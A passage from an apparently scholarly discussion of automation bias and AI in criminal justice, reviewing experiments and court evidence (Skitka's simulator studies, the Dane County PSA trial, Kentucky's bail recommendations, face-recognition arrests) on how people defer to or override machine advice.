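Some writers would remove the words "for now" from the conclusion. Thompson argued that no test could ever adequately establish that a narrow system was competent to make such decisions by itself. He thought a machine judge would need general intelligence and a sense of moral responsibility, and the only test he would trust was whether it could pass as human in ordinary life. Paar (2026) concludes that AI and judicial decision-making are structurally incompatible in ways that endless improvement can't overcome. On either view, how carefully developers work makes little difference.

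Thompson's reasoning is strongest against a machine that decides criminal cases alone, and it has much less bearing on a score that a judge sees alongside other evidence. He also asks for proof of good sense that, by his own account, nobody asks of human judges. If Paar is right, the argument from haphazard development is unnecessary for AI judges, but it could still apply to breath testers and accounting software.

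Adler and colleagues are closer to the temporary version. They call for a moratorium on any use of AI in criminal justice that affects people's liberty, to allow a thorough assessment, but they leave open whether some uses should ever resume. Even for less risky uses, they want mandatory trials on representative data before deployment and continued monitoring for drift afterwards.

The temporary version of the argument justifies putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to use a device, and it has to be applied to each device and task separately. It can't show that judges are good at the same task. A county might publish the points its checklist assigns, test the installed program against them and compare predictions with outcomes for each group every year. If the checklist did well, the county would have the tested record that the first premise requires, and the argument would give it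 no reason to prefer its judges' unaided guesses about who will miss court. A prosecutor who asks a general-purpose language model to rate a suspect's guilt has no such record.

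## Automation bias and how it is measured

Courts that use a device nobody has tested thoroughly usually count on a person to catch its mistakes. For decades, psychologists have studied how well people do this, mostly in flight simulators, hospitals and online experiments rather than courtrooms. The typical failure is automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without checking it.

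*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, takes the standard definition of automation bias from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues. It covers two kinds of mistake. A *commission error* is acting on a machine's wrong advice. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Suppose a probation officer uses software that summarises criminal records. If the summary includes a robbery that another man with the same name committed, and the officer copies it into a report, that is a commission error. If the summary leaves out a robbery recorded on page 40 of the file, and the officer doesn't check the file, that is an omission error.

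The officer might have made either mistake without the software, so researchers need to compare these decisions with ones made without it. Such mistakes also don't always show bias. An officer who can't get the file and relies on software that is nearly always right has made a reasonable decision, even if the software is wrong in that case.

### Why people stop checking

Checking takes effort, and a ready-made answer lets people avoid it. Busy people also turn their attention to tasks the machine isn't doing. Some believe the machine has better information than they do, or analyses it better. People who share a task with a machine may also feel less responsible for the result, much as members of a group often work less hard than they would alone. In a 1989 experiment, people in groups of three thought of 75% as many uses for an object as people working by themselves.

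These causes can operate together, but Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, gave attention the central role. Their review found that people monitor a machine badly when they also have manual tasks competing for their attention. This happened to experts as well as beginners, and simple practice didn't prevent it. A duty judge with forty bail hearings in a day works under much the same conditions.

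### The flight simulator experiments

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, ran the best-known experiment with Mosier and Mark Burdick of NASA. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said the results should cause alarm about cockpit design. Skitka gives the details in a report to NASA, in *Automation*.

Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target, watched four gauges for dangerous readings, and pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and displayed instructions. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and the map never were. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

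Students with the aid overlooked 41% of the events it missed, while students without an aid overlooked 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all of them.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall. This table gives the average number of correct responses. The "about 6" is the total minus the other figures in that column.

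| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled well and about 6 fewer on the others. But a student who obeyed it every time would have scored 88, so the students' own monitoring added less than one correct response per hundred.

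The participants were undergraduates earning course credit, and no lives depended on the gauges. Professionals may be more careful, but probably not enough to eliminate automation bias, since Skitka reports that a parallel NASA study found it in pilots flying in pairs.

Students who followed a wrong instruction might have seen the gauges and trusted the computer more, or they might never have looked. To find out, Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario in which an aircraft has an engine on fire. The computer reports that it is engine 1, but the gauges point to engine 2. The students made 18 choices between the computer and the gauges, with different stated reliabilities for each. On average they favoured neither, though one group leaned towards the computer and another towards the gauges. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had mostly failed to check the gauges, rather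 than checking them and dismissing what they saw. If so, contrary evidence in a court file won't help much unless someone puts it in front of the judge.

### The measured size depends on the comparison

In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed 74 studies from healthcare, aviation and research on human-computer interaction. They pooled the medical studies that allowed it and estimated that wrong advice from clinical software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%, compared with having no software. This is a relative increase, so doctors who get 20 cases in 100 wrong without software would get about 25 wrong with bad advice.

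The estimate combines only four studies, and participants in three of them had only one task. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right about competing tasks, the estimate may be too low for a busy hospital or court. But Goddard and colleagues also noted that most research found that people performed better overall with such software.

A more recent experiment with radiologists seems to show a far larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

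| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers did far worse when the suggestion was wrong. These gaps compare accuracy with wrong suggestions to accuracy with right ones, rather than to accuracy without suggestions. If the inexperienced radiologists would have got 60% right without suggestions, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 percentage points, and right suggestions raised it by 20, the rest of the gap. Goddard and colleagues' 26% measures only the harm, so the two findings aren't estimates of the same quantity.

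### Advice about guilt and reoffending

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, studied the question with a task closer to what courts do. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain each judged three criminal cases from seven witness statements. The statements in a case all pointed the same way, some more clearly than others. Participants also saw a rating of the probability of guilt, either high or low, that supposedly came from an AI system. In the third case, the rating contradicted the witnesses. Half the participants gave their own judgement (high, medium or low) before they saw the rating, and half afterwards.

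In the third case, 66% of those who judged before seeing the wrong rating gave the answer that fitted the evidence, compared with 37% of those who saw the rating first. The people who judged first were then shown the rating and had to confirm or change it. Only 43% of them gave the right answer at this step, not reliably more than the 34% in the other group at the same step.

Of the 150, 25 accepted the wrong rating outright and, by subtraction, another 67 settled on "medium", which was also wrong. Some of the 67 would have chosen "medium" anyway, because a third of those who judged first were wrong before they saw any advice. But counting only full acceptance misses people whom bad advice has made unsure of a correct answer, and in a real case that doubt might be enough to keep a defendant in jail.

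A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had participants rate the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence but the AI rating indicated guilt, people who had seen the rating put the probability at 28 on average, while people who hadn't put it at 18. When the witnesses pointed to guilt but the rating indicated innocence, the averages were 71 for people who had seen the rating and 80 for those who hadn't. So the wrong rating shifted opinions by about ten points but usually didn't reverse them.

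Correct AI advice helped in the first experiment but made no clear difference in the second, and Agudo and colleagues take this as a sign that correct AI support is less beneficial than it seems. I suspect this is largely because they had removed the more ambiguous witness statements, so people could do well alone and had little to gain from correct advice. With harder cases, advice could help more, and perhaps also mislead more.

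People seem more stubborn when they predict crimes. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) asked participants whether defendants would reoffend within two years, then showed them a computer program's prediction and let them answer again. The researchers said the program was right 68% of the time. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases.

That figure understates the program's influence, because people have no reason to change an answer the program agrees with. If a person and the program agree on 70 cases out of 100, seven changes amount to nearly a quarter of the 30 disagreements. Still, most participants usually stuck to their own view, which isn't obviously a mistake when the program is wrong in about a third of cases.

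In experiments by Green and Chen (2019), people who received an algorithm's risk estimates predicted more accurately than people who didn't, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. Participants therefore ignored or adjusted some advice they should have followed. But an observer who looked only at the cases where the algorithm was wrong could have concluded that they trusted it too much.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

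People may follow advice selectively. According to Agudo and colleagues, Green and Chen also found that participants followed the algorithm more when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this *selective adherence* in *Human AI interactions in public sector decision making*. They tested it in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants assessed three teachers using a numerical prediction of each teacher's performance and other evidence that conflicted with it. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

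*Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* explains that the researchers gave all three teachers traditional Dutch names for some participants, and gave the teacher with the lowest prediction a Moroccan name for others. In the second experiment, with 904 people, participants were more likely to follow the low prediction when that teacher had a Moroccan name. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference.

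The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and didn't find selective adherence. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly by using a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but without a similar experiment from before the scandal, nobody can tell whether these officials had changed or were never selective.

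None of the three experiments found automation bias, and the civil servants followed the algorithm less than they followed the human expert. But "no automation bias" has a narrower meaning here than in Skitka's work, namely that people deferred to a machine no more than to an expert. This comparison would not show whether they trusted both far too much.

Selective adherence could lead to unequal treatment even when a tool is equally accurate for each group. Suppose a risk score wrongly flags 10 of every 100 harmless defendants in each of two groups. If judges follow 80% of the wrong flags in one group and 50% in the other, they will jail eight of every 100 harmless defendants in the first group and five in the second. An audit of the score would show equal error rates, and an audit of how often judges override it might not reveal the difference unless it separated the groups.

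### When people reject or prefer algorithms

Researchers have also studied the opposite problem, in which people trust algorithms too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments in which participants saw forecasts made by an algorithm, a person, both or neither. Participants then chose whether the algorithm's or the person's future forecasts would determine their bonus. Those who had seen the algorithm's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person. They lost confidence in the algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake.

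In most of the experiments in *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), people estimated something, such as how popular a song would be, then received advice and could revise their answer. They moved further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed the same advice came from other people. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

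These findings conflict less than their titles suggest, because the participants in *Algorithm Aversion* had watched the algorithm make mistakes and most of those in *Algorithm Appreciation* had not. Judges seldom find out when a risk score was wrong, so they have few chances to develop the aversion that comes from seeing an algorithm err, although a single notorious case might produce it.

People also seem more inclined to trust a machine when, as in the simulator, they have other work to do and must look for contrary evidence. They resist more when they have already formed a view, know the machine is often wrong or consider themselves experts. A judge at a bail hearing may meet several of these conditions at once, some increasing trust and others reducing it, so we can't confidently predict from laboratory results how judges will behave. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, whose review includes studies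 of real courts, see little sign so far that judges rely too much on risk tools.

### How catching more errors can lower accuracy

Most measures of automation bias are based on what people do when the machine is wrong. This can be misleading, because a person who rejects a lot of advice will also reject some that is right.

Suppose a machine makes 100 yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a defendant will come back to court, and gets 90 right. Anna accepts 98% of its right advice and rejects 30% of its wrong advice. Ben is more sceptical and rejects 50% of the wrong advice, but he also rejects 10% of the right advice. Because there are only two options, rejecting wrong advice always gives the right answer.

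| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 90) | 88.2 | 81 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 10) | 3 | 5 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 91.2 | 86 |

Ben catches more of the machine's errors than Anna but makes worse decisions overall. He would have scored 90 by accepting everything. A test of only the cases where the machine is wrong would still rank him first.

In general, let *r* be the share of cases in which the machine is right, *a* the share of right advice a person accepts and *c* the share of wrong advice the person catches. Then:

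accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × c

The person does better than the machine alone if they reject more wrong answers than right ones, that is, if (1 − r) × c > r × (1 − a), or equivalently c/(1 − a) > r/(1 − r). For a machine that is right 90% of the time, r/(1 − r) is 9, so the person must be more than nine times as likely to reject advice when it is wrong as when it is right. Anna's ratio is 30% to 2%, or 15, so she does better than the machine alone, while Ben's is 50% to 10%, or 5, so he does worse.

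Ben's scepticism helps him when the machine is less accurate. If the machine is right in 70% of cases, the ratio needed falls to about 2.3, and Ben scores 78.0% to Anna's 77.6%. Their scores are equal when the machine is right about 71% of the time. Many risk tools are about that accurate, so scepticism like Ben's may be reasonable with the tools courts have, even though it would be foolish with a very good machine.

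The sum also gives all mistakes equal weight. With the 90% machine, Anna accepts seven pieces of wrong advice and rejects 1.8 pieces of right advice, while Ben accepts five and rejects nine. Ben therefore does less harm if accepting wrong advice is more than 3.6 times as harmful as rejecting right advice. That could be the case with a tool that mostly recommends jail for harmless people when it errs, if one thinks jailing a harmless person is much worse than releasing someone who then misses a hearing.

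*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI help did better than people without it, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small. It appeared mainly in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, tended to show gains.

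The results also depended on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. When the people did, the combination tended to beat both, but when the AI did, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. The formula suggests that this is because people who know a task better than the machine can probably tell when its advice is wrong, while people who know it less well reject advice more or less blindly. Courts have most reason to buy a tool for tasks that judges do badly, and on those tasks adding a judge may make the results worse.

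### Advice from language models

A risk score gives a judge a number, but a language model can also supply an argument for its answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns that fluent, assured language may convey more confidence than the answer deserves, and so make automation bias more likely. None of the studies it reviews tested this directly.

Language models can mislead professionals. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which doctors who used an advanced model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses. In a trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in the use of AI, diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Half received sound advice on every case, while the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six.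 Doctors given sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those given the flawed advice averaged 73.3%.

The second group's average includes three cases with sound advice. If the planted errors didn't lower scores in those cases, the loss in the other three was about 23 percentage points. As with the radiologists, both groups had advice, so the trial doesn't show how the doctors would have done alone. It also doesn't show whether fluent prose caused the loss, because no group received the same wrong diagnoses as a bare list.

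Real models make fewer mistakes than those in experiments that plant errors in half the cases, and their advice can then do more good than harm. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues randomly assigned 70 clinicians to diagnose cases either with conventional resources or with a language model that compared its own diagnosis with theirs. Clinicians with conventional resources scored 75%, those who saw the model's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%. The model alone scored 90%, but its lead over the clinicians it assisted wasn't statistically significant.

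Lawyers might benefit from similar help, but the medical trials had an answer key, and a prosecutor deciding whether to charge someone does not.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Telling people to be careful doesn't seem to work very well. In a second simulator experiment, Skitka tested 144 students, some alone and some in pairs, with an aid that again gave six wrong instructions. One group was told only that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, another was told that they must, and a third also received an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

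| Training | Wrong instructions followed (of 6) |
|---|---|
| Told they could check | 3.84 |
| Told they must check | 3.31 |
| Errors explained, and told they must check | 2.59 |

Only the explanation made a statistically reliable difference. It cut commission errors by about a third but had no effect on omission errors. Displaying the word "Verify" next to each instruction didn't help. So Parasuraman and Manzey seem right that training cannot prevent automation bias, if "prevent" means eliminate. EU law relies on a remedy of roughly this strength, since it calls for the people who oversee high-risk AI to stay aware of the bias.

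Adding a second person made no difference in Skitka's experiment. The "co-pilots" also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, meant to represent a real co-pilot's other duties. Two people without other tasks might have noticed more, but a probation supervisor who signs off a colleague's report usually has a caseload too.

Accountability has shown more promise. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in recruitment, cites a flight simulation in which making people answerable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced the bias. Courts would find this hard to copy, because holding a judge answerable for the accuracy of bail decisions requires a record of how they turned out, and nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released.

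Several researchers have had people commit to a judgement before seeing the advice, on the theory that this forces them to think the case through. In Green and Chen's experiments, this order produced the most accurate predictions. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) asked people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal and replace it with something similar. When the AI's advice was wrong, people who had already given their own answer followed it less often than people who saw the advice first, but they still followed it sometimes. Participants tended to dislike the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so busy officials might look for ways around them.

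The legal and medical experiments are less encouraging. Agudo and colleagues' participants lost most of the benefit of judging first as soon as they saw the wrong rating, and the order made no significant difference to Everett and colleagues' clinicians. This may be partly because an early commitment doesn't necessarily anchor people. In the Polish guilt-rating experiment, those who gave a provisional rating moved further towards whatever they read next. Judging first also leaves a record. If judges write down their views before opening the risk score, a court can later count how often the score changed those views and in which direction.

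Agudo and colleagues suggest going further by having a person decide without help, the machine then point out possible errors, and somebody else settle any disagreement. They didn't test this arrangement. Suppose a judge is right in 80% of two-way choices and the machine in 90%, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 cases, they will both be right in 72, both be wrong in 2, and disagree in 26. The machine will be right in 18 of those 26. The third person would have to review all 26 and decide more than 18 correctly for the court to do better than the machine alone.

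## What judges, police and caseworkers do with machine advice

Most of the experiments on automation bias used invented cases, but officials at work have a file, colleagues and often two lawyers arguing, and they decide whether a real person goes to jail or goes home. The best evidence on how a real judge uses a risk score comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in a randomised trial.

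### The Dane County trial

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the trial worked. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a clerk gave each new case the next number in sequence, and court staff calculated the PSA for every case. For even-numbered cases only, the judge received a printout with the three scores, the facts behind them and a recommendation. Prosecutors couldn't see the numbers in advance, so they couldn't steer a case into either group.

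The judge then chose between a *signature bond*, a signed promise to return to court, and cash bail, which a person must deposit before going home. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Sometimes the defence described the person's job and family, and the prosecution added details of the arrest or the criminal record.

The most detailed analyses cover 1,891 first hearings from the trial's first year, all held by a single judge, according to Harvard Gazette (2024). The counts in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* show how often the judge agreed with the recommendation:

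| | Score withheld | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was stricter | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and in 24.5% when the judge had. The advice therefore seems to have changed the decision in about six of every 30 cases where the two would have disagreed. Harvard Gazette mistakenly gives 30% as the share of cases in which the judge rejected the recommendation.

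The judge imposed cash bail in about 25% of cases both with and without the printout. The printout therefore had more effect on which defendants had to pay than on how many did. Imai and colleagues found hints that it made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men with high scores. They found no substantial effect on racial differences.

### Counting errors that nobody can see

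The judge can err by giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a new crime, or by imposing cash bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble with a signature bond. The first error shows up in the records, but nobody can observe the second directly, because nobody sees how that person would have behaved with a signature bond (the selective labels problem).

Random assignment lets researchers calculate the difference in needless cash bail between two groups without knowing the total in either. Both groups should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond, and each of those people gets either a signature bond or cash bail. If more of them get signature bonds in one group, fewer of them must have received cash bail.

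The counts that Imai and colleagues published, from a slightly earlier version of the data, show how this works:

| | Score withheld | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

When the judge sees the score, the first row rises by 0.7 points, which implies 0.7 fewer needless cash bails per 100 cases, and the second row falls by 1.1 points. Together, these changes imply about 1.8 fewer errors per 100 cases. By a rough calculation, though, chance alone could produce a difference of about seven errors per 100 cases in either direction. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* uses a more refined method and also finds no significant change in the judge's errors, though a small benefit or harm is still possible.

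The calculation assumes that seeing scores in some cases doesn't change how the judge decides the others. A judge who sees scores in every second case might learn which facts they count and apply those facts in every case, which would hide part of the scores' effect. The researchers report evidence that this didn't happen, but it is hard to rule out with only one judge.

### The score without the judge

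No court in the trial followed the score automatically, so the researchers had to estimate what would have happened if one had. When the recommendation was cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond, they knew how the person behaved. But when the judge imposed cash bail against the recommendation, which happened in 9% of cases without the printout, they didn't know how the person would have behaved on a signature bond, so they calculated the best and worst results the data allowed for those people.

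Even so, following every recommendation would have led to substantially more needless cash bail than the judge's decisions did, with no clear reduction in missed crimes. When the researchers gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a 2024 language model, its recommendations were also harsher than the judge's decisions.

How much this counts against the score depends on how one weighs the errors. For new crimes of any kind, the judge was clearly better than the score if a needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed crime. For violent crimes, the judge was clearly better if it is at least 0.35 times as bad. Below those weights the data were inconclusive, and the score wasn't clearly better at any weight the researchers tried.

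An adviser can do badly on this test simply by being stricter, so the result doesn't show that this judge was better than the PSA at telling dangerous people from harmless ones. The recommendation was cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in 25%. Nearly three-quarters of the people in the data committed no recorded new crime, so if a court demanded cash from 11 more people in every 100, chosen at random, about eight of those demands would be needless. The New York bail study avoided this problem by comparing judges and algorithm at the same rate of detention.

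The researchers also looked for the cases in which the judge should see the score, and found that these were only the ones with fairly high scores for both missed hearings and new crime, plus a warning for violence. Showing it only then would have prevented about one error per 100 cases. This fits Rambachan's finding that algorithms are most useful at the extremes of risk.

### What the full trial found

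*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results from all 30 months. The court's commissioners, the judicial officers who hold these hearings, moved moderately towards the advice. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner saw the score, compared with 58% when the commissioner didn't. Cash bail of $500 or less made up most of the difference.

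New crimes occurred in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it. Violent crime, missed hearings, days in jail and racial disparities did not differ significantly either.

Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may not have separated risky people from safe ones well in this county, since missed hearings rose only modestly with the score. Bail may also have had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave with a signature bond but not with cash bail. If so, even perfect advice about bail could hardly have reduced crime.

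But weak deterrence can't explain why the judge's errors didn't fall in the first-year data. Those errors depend on whether the judge picked the right people for cash bail, not on whether bail then kept them out of trouble. More likely, the score predicted poorly or the judge already knew most of what it could add.

In *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that from 3 January 2020 county staff would print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody. The final summary of these results appeared four years later. PBS Wisconsin describes a hearing for a man who had missed a court date and had three pending cases, one involving an attack on his fiancée. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash. The official called it "a close call" and ordered a signature bond, in line with the PSA.

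### Kentucky's recommendations

Close calls are also where advice had a measurable effect in Kentucky. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*, the state has used pretrial scores since 1976. In 2011 the scale ran from 0 to 24, with 0 to 5 as low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high. That June a new policy required judges to consider the score and recommended that they not require money bail from anyone at low or moderate risk.

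Officials calculated the score the same way as before, so a judge who already read it learned nothing new about any defendant from the recommendation. If advice worked only by informing people, the recommendation should have made no difference to that judge.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) estimates the effect of a lenient recommendation by comparing people just below the line between moderate and high risk, who received one, with people just above it, who did not. The two groups already differed before June 2011, so Albright measured how much the gap grew. Decisions not to require money bail rose by about 40% among people just below the line.

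Part of that rise could have come from judges who had ignored the scores until the policy made them look. Albright estimated that judges had used the scores in about 80% of cases before the change, and on that basis put the effect of the recommendation itself at 30% to 40%. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing minor charges with no risk factors, whom judges could easily recognise as low risk without a score.

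Albright thinks the recommendation influenced judges because those who followed it could share the blame with its designers if a released defendant committed a crime. The results fit that explanation, but judges may also have taken the recommendation as the state's view of how lenient they should be. Either way, a legislature can change decisions by attaching different advice to the same score, without improving anyone's predictions.

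Releases without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the policy began, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016, according to The Intercept (2020). Megan Stevenson, the law professor who measured the decline, said judges "were going back to their prior ways".

Researchers disagree about how the policy affected racial gaps. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) cites research showing that Kentucky judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, which widened the gap in releases. Stevenson found no effect on the racial gap in detention after allowing for trends that varied across the state. Both findings could be true, since judges might treat people with the same score differently while larger regional changes have more effect on the totals.

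Elsewhere, the effect of the advice has varied from court to court. *Judging Risk* discusses a case in which a federal judge found that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from release recommendations as much as 66% of the time. In Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, the use of money bail fell after the county adopted the PSA in 2014, and more people went home on a promise to return, with no increase in missed hearings or new crime. Arnold Ventures' *Pretrial Reform in Mecklenburg County Leads to Increased Pretrial Release* reports these findings from a study of more than 60,000 people by the research organisation MDRC. Arnold Ventures paid for the PSA's development. The county also trained its judges and changed other policies at the time, so the PSA may not be what caused the improvement.

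### Overrides in Virginia and silence in Pennsylvania

In Virginia, judges used a risk score at sentencing, where they have more aims to balance than at a bail hearing. Stevenson and Doleac found that people with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores shorter ones. But they found no clear drop in reoffending, and judges seemed to use the score less over time. A 2018 brief from the American Constitution Society notes that judges vary widely in how readily they release low-risk defendants.

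Judges' freedom to override the tool protected young defendants but exposed Black defendants to unequal treatment. Being young raises a defendant's score, but many judges regard youth as a reason for mercy. According to Pruss, young people's sentences would have become longer if judges had always followed the tool. Judges also sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score.

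Pennsylvania's judges mostly don't use the state's sentencing tool. Pruss interviewed judges and other officials about the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which the state introduced in July 2020. The judges called it "useless" and "a waste of time". Fifteen of the 86 judges Pruss approached took part, and they were probably more familiar with such tools than most. The state's early analysis found that the tool had no effect on sentencing.

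Even strong supporters of risk assessment disliked the tool, so distrust of algorithms doesn't explain this well. After years of public criticism, the state sentencing commission had removed most of what the tool showed. A judge now sees only the words "Additional Information" for a person with a low or high score, and "NA" for everybody else. "Additional Information" is a suggestion to order a background report on the defendant, but the judge can't tell from it whether the risk is low or high. Counties also have their own customs about when to order such reports, and information about the tool often didn't reach judges properly.

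### The few judges who improve on the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested whether judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city overrode machine recommendations in the right cases. Release rates fell sharply at the point where the recommendation changed from release to detention, so judges were paying attention to the advice. But they also overrode it often, for both low-risk and high-risk defendants.

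The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, which removed the advantage lenient judges had in Dane County. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The successful judges seemed to make more use of relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking events. They seemed able to recognise a real exception, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, without seeing exceptions too often. A court can't easily tell in advance which of its judges have this skill. It could check afterwards how their overrides turned out, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little evidence so far on when overrides help.

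### Caseworkers who noticed wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created an accidental test of the same ability outside the courts. When someone phones the county about possible child abuse or neglect, a screener decides whether to send an investigator. A program gives the screener a score for the risk that the child will later be removed from home. For a time, the program miscalculated some scores and nobody realised.

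*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores that screeners saw with the ones the program should have shown. It reports that screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval.

The screeners didn't know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and could look up the family's records. A low score for a family with a long history would have looked odd to someone who had read the file. The study shows that screeners caught software errors, but not that their decisions protected more children, because a correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a child. Pruss describes another study of child-neglect screening in Pennsylvania, in which call screeners reduced the gap between Black and white children that the algorithm alone would have produced.

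### Ratings that officials rarely change

Spanish officials seem far more likely to accept a machine's advice. The newspaper *La Vanguardia* reported in 2021 that prison staff in Catalonia changed the rating from RisCanvi, a tool that estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending, in only 3.2% of cases. Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the danger to victims of domestic violence, and the *New York Times* reported in 2024 that they accepted its rating about 95% of the time.

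Figures like these suggest automation bias but don't prove it. Both systems calculate a rating from staff's answers to a set of questions, so the rating already reflects some of their own judgement. An officer who thinks a woman is in great danger may answer the doubtful questions in ways that raise the rating, and then have no reason to change it.

Nobody has measured how often the Spanish police would reach the system's rating without seeing it, though the Dane County trial measured this for its judge. The system hardly influences the police if they would have agreed with 94% of its ratings anyway, but it influences them a great deal if they would have agreed with only 70%.

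### Arrests after face-recognition matches

Stronger evidence of harmful deference comes from police use of face recognition. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop, a crime he hadn't committed. Software had matched a blurry security image to his driving licence photo. Police then showed that photo, among others, to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on the recording, and she picked Williams. He spent about 30 hours in custody.

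The photo line-up added very little evidence, though it seemed to confirm the match. The software searches a huge collection of faces for those most like the image, so an innocent person it selects will usually resemble the culprit. Anyone who then compares the image with a handful of photos is likely to pick the same wrong person. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit's police may not arrest someone based on a match alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one.

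In January 2025 the *Washington Post* counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after facial recognition matches. It found that 15 police departments had arrested people the software identified, with no independent evidence linking them to the crime. In most of the eight cases, ordinary steps such as checking an alibi would probably have cleared the suspect.

We can't tell from these cases how often police defer to a match, because nobody has counted the matches that detectives looked into and dropped, and some innocent people may have pleaded guilty and so never been counted. But in some of the cases, police stopped investigating once they had a match, when they should have treated it as a lead to check.

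### Court orders with invented law

Judges can defer to machines too, at least through their staff. In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings in civil cases after lawyers pointed out serious mistakes. An opinion by Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey contained made-up quotations and described earlier cases wrongly. An order by Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi named people who weren't parties to the case.

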